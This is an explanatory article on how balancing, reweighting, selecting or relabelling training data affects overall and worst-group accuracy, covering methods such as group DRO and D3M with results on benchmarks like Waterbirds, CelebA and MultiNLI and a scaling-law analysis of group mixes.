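The benefit of discarding data depends on the tails of the distribution. If the values are spread evenly between two fixed limits, both samples reach almost to the limits, and discarding data does not change the decision boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues found similar results for groups of unequal size within equally common classes, where the imbalance tilts the boundary instead of shifting it.

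### Group DRO

Fixed weights rest on the assumption that the smallest groups need the most help. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to which groups have the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a widely used version. Its objective is to choose the model whose highest group loss is as low as possible:

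minimise, over all models, the largest of (loss on group 1, loss on group 2, …)

Training starts with a weight for each group. At each step, the algorithm draws an example, computes its loss and increases its group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model in proportion to the group's new weight. A group the model keeps getting wrong gains influence until its loss falls. This method took less than 5% longer than standard training for the same number of passes through the data.

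Group DRO also fails if the model memorises the training set. On CelebA with ordinary settings, both standard training and group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, despite near-perfect training accuracy on every group. Stronger regularisation solved this by limiting how closely the model fits its training data, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for standard training, and an average accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 95.8%.

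A further adjustment gives small groups extra priority because models overfit them more easily. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### The early benchmark results

The 2019 experiments compared all three approaches on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For MultiNLI, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue is a word such as "no" or "never" in the second sentence, which is more common in contradictions. Each cell gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy:

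| Dataset | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Reweighting lowered average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, and on MultiNLI it lowered worst-group accuracy as well. The researchers suggested that reweighting overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others.

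The 2020 study by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied the size of a neural network trained on CelebA:

| Method | Model size | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Large | 4.6% | over 50% |
| Reweighting | Small | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Reweighting | Large | below 11.3% | over 60% |
| Subsampling | Large | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Standard training also left worst-group error above 50% in small models, so model size alone was not the problem. Subsampling with a large model used only 3.4% of the images, but it had slightly lower average error and much lower worst-group error than reweighting with a small model. Its average accuracy was still 6.5 points lower than with standard training. Because blond men are so rare, accuracy for everyone else must have fallen by about 7 points on average.

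This 6.5-point loss is more than three times the 2.0-point loss in the 2019 study on the same dataset. The earlier experiments applied reweighting or group DRO to all the images and used a larger network pretrained on other photographs. The later ones trained a different, shallower network, so discarding images cannot account for the entire 6.5 points.

Idrissi and colleagues then compared seven methods on these three datasets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. Two of the methods balance only the labels, such as blond and not blond, so they can be used when nobody has recorded the groups. Another, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, duplicates the examples it misclassified and trains a second model on the enlarged dataset.

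| Method | Average worst-group accuracy | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 74 |
| Label subsampling | 69.6% | 19 |
| Label reweighting | 76.2% | 39 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 33 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and group subsampling scored 68.9%. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. The words used as a cue in MultiNLI appear in only 7% of its sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Group subsampling removes this weak cue but discards 96% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suspected that the loss of data cancelled the benefit.

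Label subsampling did worse than standard training overall, perhaps because it can discard most of an already small group. On CivilComments its worst-group accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 61.3% for standard training.

Standard training was an unusually strong baseline in this comparison. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8% in the 2019 study, and group subsampling added only 6 points. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and selected the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. When they selected by average accuracy instead, the four-dataset score fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 10.4 for group subsampling. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy may therefore provide some of the benefit that other studies attribute to balancing.

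Subsampling was also the least sensitive to regularisation. With only weak regularisation, its average score fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. Training of the best reweighted model on CelebA stopped so early that it had used only about 44% of the majority examples, which made the model resemble a subsampled one. The comparison does not include average accuracy, so it does not show which method lost the least overall accuracy.

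### Newer results on the same benchmarks

More recent work reports average accuracy as well. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes a method that finds the groups automatically by clustering examples, transforms the model's features to reduce the influence of spurious cues, and trains a new classifier on a balanced sample:

| Dataset | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, repaired | Worst-group accuracy, standard | Worst-group accuracy, repaired |
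|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.30% | 95.65% | 72.60% | 91.12% |
| CelebA | 95.60% | 88.70% | 47.20% | 84.27% |
| MultiNLI | 82.09% | 80.43% | 68.11% | 73.12% |
| CivilComments | 92.34% | 87.19% | 57.06% | 79.51% |

Average accuracy fell by about 1.7 points on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, 5.2 on CivilComments and 6.9 on CelebA. The CelebA loss is close to that from subsampling in 2020, for similar worst-group accuracy. AFR, a competing method in the same comparison, had an average accuracy of 91.3% on CelebA and a worst-group accuracy of 82.0%. The method with the 6.9-point loss was therefore 2.3 points more accurate than AFR on the worst group, but 2.6 points less accurate on average.

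Other results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that oversampling and reweighting the labels left average accuracy almost unchanged on all four datasets. Subsampling consistently did worse, which the paper attributes to a lack of data. Last-layer retraining, which updates only the layer that turns a trained network's features into predictions, also had about the same average accuracy as standard training. One likely reason is that the network has already learned its features from all the data.

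On Waterbirds, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports that a rebalancing method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one to two points. The minority groups make up 5% of the training set, so if both gained 23.5 points, that would add about 1.2 points to overall accuracy and offset most of the loss. The method flagged about twice as many examples as the minority groups contained, but this did little harm because upweighting a majority example that the model already classifies correctly changes little. The result comes from a single training run.

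Partial subsampling may be better than complete balance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes an experiment on tissue images in which the hospital that supplied an image was a spurious cue. The researchers kept 100 positive examples and varied the number of negative ones. Average accuracy over the groups was lowest with equal numbers, because the model had too little data to learn good features. It rose with a moderate surplus of negatives and fell again when the surplus was 30-fold. The total number of examples varied with the mix, so the experiment does not show which mix is best for a fixed total.

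### When groups and labels are both imbalanced

When a label is rare, overall accuracy is a poor measure of what is lost by balancing the data. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic bank data modelled on real applications, with 900,000 training examples. Of these, 1.1% were fraudulent and 4.3% belonged to customers aged 50 or over. The smallest combination of label and group, fraud by older customers, had 1,332 examples, so cutting all four combinations to that size left 5,328 examples, or 0.6% of the data.

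Before balancing, logistic regression was 99% accurate but caught almost no fraud. A model that never predicted fraud would have been just as accurate. After balancing, it caught 76% of fraud and its accuracy was 76%. The test data for the models trained on balanced data must have been balanced too, although Yalcin and colleagues describe the test set as unbalanced. They report that 77% of the fraud alerts were correct, but with 1.1% fraud, a model with this accuracy and detection rate would be right in only about 3% of its alerts. In the original population, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 77%, some 22 points lower than before balancing, almost entirely because of false alarms.

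Balancing the fraud label alone gave the same 76% accuracy, which suggests that balancing the label caused most of the loss in accuracy. Yalcin and colleagues then searched for intermediate mixes that better combine fairness and fraud detection.

Reweighting can also hide a loss behind unchanged accuracy. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied a common scheme by Kamiran and Calders, which gives each example a weight based on both its group and its label:

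weight = (share of the group × share of the label) ÷ share of that combination

Reweighting keeps each group's original total weight but makes the positive label equally common in each group. In one simulated condition, the minority made up 20% of the data. The positive rate was 13.5% in the minority and 10% in the majority, so the overall rate was 10.7%. A positive minority example received a weight of 10.7/13.5 = 0.79, and a positive majority example received 10.7/10 = 1.07.

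For logistic regression with group membership as a feature, these weights move every prediction for a group towards the overall base rate. The original predicted risk needed for a positive prediction rises from 50% to about 56% for the minority and falls to about 48% for the majority. The minority's threshold moves further because the overall base rate is closer to the majority's.

Across 3,000 simulated datasets and six types of model, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. But with logistic regression, the share of positive minority cases that the model missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. For every 10,000 minority members, the model made 154 fewer positive predictions. Of these, 82 would have been correct and about 72 would have been false alarms, so the total number of mistakes hardly changed. In a medical setting, the model would fail to detect a condition in 82 more patients.

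The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but 74% of that change came from worse results for the minority. When the minority instead had the lower base rate, its rate of missed cases fell by 11.2 points. These simulations assume that the labels are correct. If doctors had overlooked many cases in a group, its recorded base rate would be too low, and raising its predicted risk could correct an error.

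Kumar and Rose tested oversampling, reweighting and two ways of creating synthetic examples on predicting which heart-failure patients would die in hospital. In simulations, the methods only added noise when the features predicted the outcome the same way for both groups. When that relationship differed between the groups, reweighting and oversampling helped the under-represented group.

On real records from two medical centres, no method consistently improved the models' ability to rank patients by risk within each group, and some made it worse. Reweighting and oversampling raised the share of deaths detected by up to 3 percentage points for some groups in one set of models, but the gain disappeared when the researchers chose the decision threshold for accuracy. An existing clinical formula was 93–96% accurate over time at one centre but identified none of the deaths.

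### Balancing image–text data

Models that learn from images and captions pose a different problem because they have no fixed list of labels. CLIP, for example, learns which captions belong with which images. Developers can then use it to classify images by comparing them with category names, or to retrieve images that match a description.

*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained over 150 such models, most of them on a billion image–text pairs. Its algorithm searches for weights between 0 and 1 that equalise the numbers of men and women and remove the correlation between gender and occupation. It then keeps each example with a probability given by its weight. This retained about 90% of the data, compared with the 3.4% for CelebA.

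Balancing improved image classification on average but made retrieval worse. The researchers traced both effects to the content of the discarded examples. Balancing removed images of people, so other images made up a larger share of the training set. Most classification benchmarks contain few people, but more than 40% of the images in COCO, a retrieval benchmark, include them. The loss in retrieval therefore had little to do with the number of examples.

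The loss disappeared in a later experiment with better data and a newer type of model, SigLIP. The researchers removed poorly matched image-caption pairs, then trained on 10 billion examples with and without balancing. Balancing raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large classification benchmark, from 77.0% to 77.5%. The share of COCO images with a correct caption among the model's top five choices rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, and the four other quality measures improved by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

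Overall accuracy rose, but much of the bias remained. The researchers measured bias by showing the model one man and one woman and asking which had a given occupation. For the most unequal occupation, the gap between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman fell from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces and from 38.2 to 33.7 on another.

In the CLIP experiments, using balanced data for only the last 10% of training largely removed the model's general tendency to favour one gender, so developers can fix this in an existing model with fairly little extra training. Associations between gender and occupation faded gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, and reducing them substantially required balanced data from the start.

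## Can changing a few chosen examples replace balancing?

Balancing treats every example from a large group alike, so it discards or downweights useful examples along with harmful ones. An alternative is to estimate which individual examples make a model worse for an under-represented group and change only those. This can raise worst-group accuracy as much as balancing does while deleting far less data. Overall accuracy barely falls in some tests, but appears to fall by several points in at least one.

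### Data attribution

Data attribution estimates how much each training example raises or lowers a model's performance on a given test case. The basic definition compares two models:

attribution of example *i* for test case *z* = (score on *z* after training on all the data) − (score on *z* after training without *i*)

A common score is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label. The score is 0 at 50% confidence and about 2.2 at 90%. A training example with a negative attribution makes the model less confident in the correct label.

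Calculating this directly for 50,000 training examples would mean training 50,000 extra models, so researchers use approximations. One of them, TRAK, trains about a hundred models and compares gradients, which describe how small changes to a model's parameters would alter its score on an example. If a training example and a test case have similar gradients, learning from the first tends to change the prediction for the second. TRAK estimates the effect of removing ten examples by adding up their separate effects. This can fail when examples resemble each other. For instance, removing both of two near-identical photographs may change a lot, even if removing only one changes little.

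### How D3M chooses what to remove

In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) use attribution in a method called Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M). D3M requires group labels for a validation set, but not for the much larger training set.

The developer first trains a standard model, records its average loss on each validation group, and estimates the attribution of every training example for every validation case. Averaging these attributions within a group shows how much an example helps or harms that group. D3M then combines the averages into an alignment score:

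alignment score of example *i* = sum over groups of (weight of the group × average attribution of *i* for the group)

weight of a group = exp(loss on the group) ÷ sum over all groups of exp(loss)

Groups with higher losses get more weight, but the other groups still get some. The developer removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest.

If the loss is 0.2 on the majority and 1.2 on the minority, their weights are 27% and 73%. A training example that raises the majority's average score by 0.010 and lowers the minority's by 0.005 then has an alignment score of 0.27 × 0.010 − 0.73 × 0.005 = −0.001, so D3M removes it. But if the majority makes up 90% of the population, this example raises the population's average score by 0.9 × 0.010 − 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0085. Because the formula does not account for group shares, D3M can remove examples that help most people,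 and nothing in the method prevents overall accuracy from falling.

A variant, Auto-D3M, needs no group labels. It assumes that predictions for a badly served group depend on different training examples from predictions for everyone else. For each class, it finds the direction in which the validation cases' lists of attributions vary most. It then treats the 35% of cases at the less accurate end as the disadvantaged group and applies D3M. This direction need not correspond to a group anyone cares about. On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the researchers chose a direction by inspection because it separated pairs with negation from those without.

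### The CelebA age test

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on a version of CelebA in which the model classifies faces as young or old. Young women and old men are over-represented, with 40,000 training images compared with 10,000 for old women and young men. A model can therefore use gender as a spurious cue for age.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Group-balanced accuracy |
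|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 56.7% | 78.0% |
| Subsampling | Training and validation sets | 68.5% | 77.6% |
| Reweighting | Training and validation sets | 75.6% | 80.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 74.8% | 80.9% |
| D3M | Validation set | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Auto-D3M | Nowhere | 76.0% | 80.1% |

D3M beats subsampling by 7 points and removes about 10,000 images instead of 30,000. However, it only ties with reweighting, which removes none. Its main advantage over reweighting here is that it needs fewer group labels, but it takes more computation because it has to estimate attributions.

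D3M compares better on other tasks. Its worst-group accuracy was 6 points higher than reweighting's on Waterbirds and 7.6 points higher on MultiNLI. Group DRO did slightly better than D3M on MultiNLI and on recognising blond hair. The Waterbirds result may be partly due to the validation set, which has 133 examples from the worst group, compared with 56 in the training set.

### Whether D3M preserves overall accuracy

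Jain and colleagues write that their approach can preserve accuracy on datasets with unequal groups. Their main results table contains only worst-group accuracy. The appendix adds group-balanced accuracy, which can rise while overall accuracy falls. Together, the two measures still narrow the range of possible changes in overall accuracy.

On the age task, the worst-served group gained at least 18.9 points, but group-balanced accuracy rose by only 3.1, so the other three groups must have lost at least 2.2 points on average. Assuming the population has the same group shares as the training set, and the worst-served group makes up 10% of it, overall accuracy would hardly change if the other groups each lost 2.2 points. It would fall by about 0.7 points if the whole loss were in the two large groups.

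The loss must be larger for blond hair. After D3M, the four groups had an average accuracy of 91.1%, and none was below 90.0%. Overall accuracy with CelebA's group shares would therefore be at most 91.9%, which would require every group except the largest, non-blond women, to be at 90.0%. A similar calculation gives standard training an overall accuracy of at least 92.7%, assuming that blond men were its worst-served group, so D3M lost at least 0.8 points. If the standard model's overall accuracy was about 95%, as in earlier studies of CelebA, the loss was 3 to 5 points, which is similar to the loss from balancing.

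The direct evidence for preserved accuracy comes from ImageNet, where the researchers repaired one class at a time. The standard model's accuracy was 35.6% on strawberries that were not on a plate and 22.6% on red wolves with red coats. D3M raised these figures to 51.9% and 52.4%. Across four such repairs, overall accuracy fell from 63.97% to between 63.70% and 63.88%. These losses are small, but each repaired class is only one of 1,000, so even misclassifying every image in it would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The test therefore shows that D3M did little damage to unrelated classes, but not that overall accuracy would hold up when the groups make up the whole population.

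Mislabelled examples may explain part of why the age task lost so little overall accuracy. The most harmful categories included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Jain and colleagues looked at random images from these categories and found that many had labelling errors. Deleting an example with a wrong age label can help every group, whereas deleting a correct but unusual example removes useful information. But the error they describe, platinum blond hair recorded as grey, is in the hair annotation, which the age model does not use, so it is unclear how many of the age labels were wrong. Removing the five most harmful categories entirely raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, about 7 points below the level reached by selecting individual images.

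### Influence-based reweighting

A developer can reduce the weight of harmful examples instead of deleting them. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. It uses the gradient of that example's loss and the curvature of the average loss, which determines how far the parameters move. *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) uses this approach with group labels only for the validation set.

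Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, give each example its own weight. Their method estimates each example's influence on fairness and predictive performance, then looks for weights that satisfy constraints on both. They report that, on several tabular datasets, this achieved equal opportunity (equal chances for people whose true label is positive) without the usual loss of performance.

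The finding that overall accuracy does not fall is experimental, applies to this fairness measure, and relies on estimates that are most accurate for small changes. Standard training ends near the lowest point of the average training loss, where the slope is close to zero, so small changes to the model's parameters barely affect that loss. For larger changes, the increase in loss grows roughly with the square of the distance the parameters move, so moving them twice as far raises the loss by about four times as much. A moderate repair can therefore add almost nothing to the loss even when a complete one adds a lot. A repair can also introduce new errors for one group while overall accuracy stays the same, as Ionescu and colleagues found with a simpler reweighting scheme.

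In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reran Li and Liu's method with different fairness targets. With logistic regression, targeting demographic parity lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on the Adult income data, 2.5 on Communities and Crime, 1.5 on German Credit and 0.3 on COMPAS. Targeting equal false positive rates, a measure related to equal opportunity, lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on any of the four datasets. With a neural network, the same target reduced the gap in false positive rates from 11.3 to 2.1 points on Adult, with a loss of 0.2 points of accuracy, and from 8.0 to 4.4 points on COMPAS, with a loss of 0.9. Li and Liu's result therefore holds approximately for a measure similar to equal opportunity, but not for demographic parity.

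#### IFFair

Yang and colleagues' own method, IFFair, estimates how removing each example would change the total loss on each of two groups. If removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one, the example is a candidate for a lower weight. One version gives every selected candidate the same weight. The other sets each weight individually, reducing the weights as little as possible while meeting targets for fairness and predictive performance.

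The table compares the second version with weights that give every combination of group and label equal influence. All the models are neural networks, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: balanced weights | Accuracy: IFFair | Gap: standard | Gap: balanced weights | Gap: IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
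| Adult | 84.2% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 19.3 | 20.2 | 17.3 |
| COMPAS | 62.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% | 16.0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| Communities and Crime | 81.0% | 74.4% | 79.5% | 43.2 | 32.0 | 38.2 |
| MEPS (health care use) | 85.2% | 78.5% | 85.2% | 11.6 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| LSAC (bar exam) | 90.6% | 77.1% | 90.7% | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| German Credit | 76.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 13.5 | 25.3 | 4.0 |
| Bank (subscriptions) | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.8% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

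IFFair lost at most 1.5 points of accuracy, while balanced weights lost up to 13.6. Much of the loss from balanced weights probably came from balancing the labels as well as the groups. But IFFair closed only a tenth of the gap on Adult, and balanced weights reduced the gap more than IFFair did on Communities and Crime and COMPAS. Balanced weights also came closer to equal error rates on all three datasets.

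With logistic regression, IFFair appeared to raise accuracy on LSAC by 6.8 points, from 71.0% to 77.8%. The neural network scored 90.6% on the same dataset without repair, so the gain reflects the weak logistic regression baseline more than the repair.

### Relabelling and the price of diversity

Another option is to change some of the labels. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, reports that reweighting can preserve more accuracy than relabelling, although it may make models less stable. The accuracy lost by relabelling depends on whether the original labels were right.

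Bandi and Bertsimas (2021), in *The Price of Diversity*, assume that past decisions may contain bias. Their method flips labels and fits a model at the same time, choosing flips that make the labels easier to predict. It turns positive labels into negative ones in the group with the higher positive rate, and makes the same number of opposite changes in the other group. The total number of people selected stays the same. To reduce the gap in positive rates to a tolerance ε, the method must change this fraction of all labels:

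fraction changed = 2 × share of group 1 × share of group 2 × (original gap − ε)

In the earlier lending example, 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in the other would repay. The method would change 15 labels in each group, giving each group 45 positive labels. If the original labels were correct, a lender that followed the new labels exactly would reject 15 people who would repay and approve 15 who would not, so its accuracy would be 85% instead of 100%. The same changes could correct mistakes if the original labels were biased.

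Bandi and Bertsimas do not measure the price in accuracy. They define it as the change in the average qualifications or other relevant attributes of the people selected, in standard deviations. They also report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Dataset and groups | Original gap in positive labels | Change in average attributes | AUC before | AUC after |
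|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, race | 30.3 points | Admission test score down 0.013, law school grades up 0.008 | 0.867 | 0.856 |
| Bar exam, gender | 2.1 points | Scores and grades up 0.009 on average | 0.867 | 0.864 |
| COMPAS, race | 29 points | All changes below 0.15 | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| Credit default, gender | 3.3 points | Credit limit, bills and payments down 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.740 | 0.748 |

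The price of fairness was negative for gender in the bar exam data because the women the method selected had higher scores than the men they replaced. But the original gap was so small that the method had to change at most about 1% of the labels. Equalising the credit data required changing at most 1.6%.

The losses are also small partly because the method explicitly limits how far each average can move. An average over everyone selected can also hide larger changes within groups. In the bar exam data, the average law school grade of Black students with a predicted pass fell from 0.74 to 0.89 standard deviations below the overall mean, while the average for white students with a predicted pass rose from 0.24 to 0.28 above it. AUC does not show how much accuracy is lost either, because it measures how well a model ranks people, not how many decisions are wrong at a given threshold.

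The assumption that labels are biased is more plausible for some datasets than for others. The COMPAS labels in this study are a commercial program's risk ratings, which could be unfair. The credit labels record whether people defaulted on a payment. Men defaulted slightly more often, so the method equalised the rates partly by relabelling some women who had not defaulted as defaulters. If the payment records are correct, this adds errors to the training data and makes some women look riskier than they were.

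### Relabelling by members of the minority

The people who supply training data can also change labels themselves. Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for the People, by the People*, study a minority that coordinates to do this without the developer's help. On a platform that learns from clicks, for example, members could click on items they would normally ignore.

The method is meant to identify minority members with negative labels who would probably have had positive ones if they belonged to the majority. One version trains a model on majority data only and uses it to score these people. Two others compare each person with similar members of the majority. The method then changes the labels of those with the highest scores to positive. In an illustration with artificial data, unfairness was measured as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Changing 66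 labels reduced it by more than 75% with a negligible increase in error.

Ben-Dov and colleagues tested the approach on six real datasets, including COMPAS, Adult and Waterbirds. They kept the original labels in the test data, so a model that learned the new labels could lose measured accuracy. They describe the loss as slight but show it only in graphs. The gains levelled off once about 30% of the minority took part. Choosing people by score was more efficient than choosing them at random. The version that used a model trained on the majority needed fewer label changes than "massaging", an older method that relabels both groups. Information about 10 majority members was enough for a similar trade-off between error and fairness, though the minority sometimes had to change more labels.

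Beyond a certain number of relabelled examples, unfairness began to rise again because the model started to disadvantage the majority. Minority labels may also have too little influence on the model. Ben-Dov and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the majority is large and its most extreme examples determine the decision boundary. The model classifies the majority perfectly but does no better than chance on the minority, no matter how the minority changes its labels.

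Relabelling also assumes that the same features should predict the outcome in both groups. If majority candidates for a management job have more formal education and minority candidates have more practical experience, comparing the two groups may identify the wrong people to relabel. In the experiments, methods that a company can apply itself achieved equal error rates only with a much higher overall error. The minority could not achieve equal error rates alone by relabelling. When the increase in overall error was small, the two approaches achieved similar fairness.

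## Which mix of groups gives the highest overall accuracy?

Discarding, reweighting and relabelling all start from a fixed set of examples, but developers who are still collecting data can also choose how many examples to take from each group. Under a simple model of how errors fall as data grow, the mix with the highest overall accuracy usually gives small groups more than their share of the population, and giving every group an equal share reduces overall accuracy little or not at all. In experiments, overall accuracy barely changes across a wide range of mixes, although accuracy for individual groups can change a lot.

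### How a group's loss falls with more data

Rolf and colleagues describe the expected loss on a group with a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the amount of data:

loss on a group = σ² × *n*ₓ^(−*p*) + τ² × *n*^(−*q*) + δ

Here *n*ₓ is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total number from all groups. The first term is the part of the loss that only the group's own examples can reduce. Its size depends on σ², and *p* determines how quickly it falls. Doubling the group's examples halves this term if *p* is 1, but reduces it by only 7% if *p* is 0.1. Examples from any group reduce the second term, and δ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The values of σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups, but the basic version of the law uses the same *p* and *q* for every group.

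Suppose a model predicts wages from years of experience. Each extra year adds the same amount to wages in both groups, but the groups' starting wages differ. Data from both groups help estimate the value of an extra year, but only a group's own data help estimate its starting wage. For linear models of this kind, Rolf and colleagues show that the squared error contains one term proportional to 1/*n*ₓ and another proportional to 1/*n*, so *p* and *q* are both 1. If the developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data don't help and τ is 0. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction, σ is 0 and the mix makes no difference.

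### The best training share

Overall loss and overall accuracy are both averages over groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. When the loss only counts mistakes, minimising it maximises overall accuracy.

When the total number of examples is fixed, the mix affects only the first term of the law. Let *s* be a group's population share and *a* its training share, so that *n*ₓ = *a* × *n*. The developer then has to minimise

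sum over groups of *s* × σ² × *a*^(−*p*)

while keeping the training shares equal to 1 in total. At the minimum, a small increase in any group's training share must bring the same benefit, because otherwise the developer could do better by moving examples from one group to another. The benefit of a small increase is *p* × *s* × σ² × *a*^(−(*p*+1)). Setting this to the same constant for every group and solving for *a* gives

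best training share ∝ (*s* × σ²)^(1/(*p*+1))

The developer divides each of these values by their sum to get shares. The shares do not depend on the size of the dataset or on τ, *q* or δ.

Take a minority that makes up 10% of the population, with *p* = 1 and the same σ² in both groups. The exponent is 1/2, so the two values are √0.1 = 0.316 and √0.9 = 0.949. The minority's best training share is 0.316 ÷ (0.316 + 0.949) = 25%. The table shows the part of the loss that depends on the mix, in units of σ²/*n*:

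| Minority's training share | Minority's loss | Majority's loss | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

Equal shares therefore do not lower overall accuracy compared with proportional shares, and they cut this part of the minority's loss by four-fifths. Compared with the best mix, they raise this part of the overall loss by 25%. Small groups should get extra examples because the first few hundred from a group improve a model much more than the same number added to a group that already has thousands.

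Equal and proportional shares give exactly the same loss only when *p* = 1. With *p* = 0.5, the best minority share is 19%, and equal shares give a loss 12% higher than proportional ones. As *p* approaches zero, the best training share approaches the population share.

The tie also requires σ² to be equal for the two groups. If σ² were nine times as large for the minority, equal shares would be best. If it were nine times as large for the majority, the best minority share would be 10%, the same as in the population. A small group that is easy to learn may therefore need no extra examples.

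Rolf and colleagues proved that when there are more than two groups with equal values of σ², every group below the average size should get at least its population share of the training data. Some groups above the average size should too. In a population split 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, with *p* = 1, the 30% group's best training share is about 35%.

The best mix for training a model differs from the best mix for testing one. Dividing a test set among groups is like dividing a survey sample, a problem Jerzy Neyman addressed in an influential 1934 paper. The most precise estimate of a fixed model's average loss comes from sampling each group in proportion to its population share times the standard deviation of its losses. If losses vary equally in both groups, a test set for measuring overall accuracy should be 10% minority, even though the best training set in the example is 25% minority.

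### Collecting compared with discarding

The comparison above assumes that the total stays fixed, as it might when a developer has money to label 1,000 examples. Discarding existing data reduces the total. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the part of the overall loss that depends on each group's own data is

σ² × (0.1/100 + 0.9/900) = 0.002 × σ²

If the developer discards 800 majority examples, it becomes

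σ² × (0.1/100 + 0.9/100) = 0.010 × σ²

This is five times as much. The minority gains nothing because it still has 100 examples, and its total loss may rise because the model has fewer examples to learn what the groups have in common. A new sample of 500 examples from each group would also have equal shares, but its figure would be 0.002 × σ², the same as before discarding. Keeping all the original examples and collecting 800 more from the minority would lower the figure to about 0.0011 × σ².

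Subsampling raised worst-group accuracy substantially on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though this law and effective sample size both imply that discarding data can only do harm. The law must therefore leave out something that matters on those datasets.

### Where the law breaks down

The law leaves out spurious cues, among other things. Under the law, an extra majority example can never raise the minority's loss, but on Waterbirds it can, by making the model rely more on the background.

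The law also has no term for conflict between groups. Its remaining loss δ is the same for every mix, so under the law the mix would not matter with unlimited data. But when a single model cannot fit both groups, each group's share of the training data still determines which one the model fits better, however much data there is.

Finally, the law treats all examples from other groups as equally useful. Rolf and colleagues tested this on ISIC, a collection of skin images from several medical studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images showed benign lesions. When the researchers removed SONIC, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. More generally, removing studies with few malignant lesions sometimes improved results on studies with many, possibly because it changed how common malignant lesions were in the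 training data.

### Tests on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues varied the training shares of two groups in each of five datasets while keeping the total fixed. They repeated each test ten times and fitted a version of the law that allows a different *p* for each group:

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Training examples | Fitted *p* for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Whether a pictured animal or vehicle moves by land or air | Animals, vehicles | 10,000 | 0.47, 0.54 |
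| ISIC | Whether a skin lesion is malignant | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 4,092 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Goodreads | Star rating from the text of a book review | History, fantasy | 50,000 | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Mooc | Whether a student earns an online course certificate | Up to secondary education, higher education | 3,897 | 0.14, 0.07 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Women, men | 10,771 | 0.02, 0.21 |

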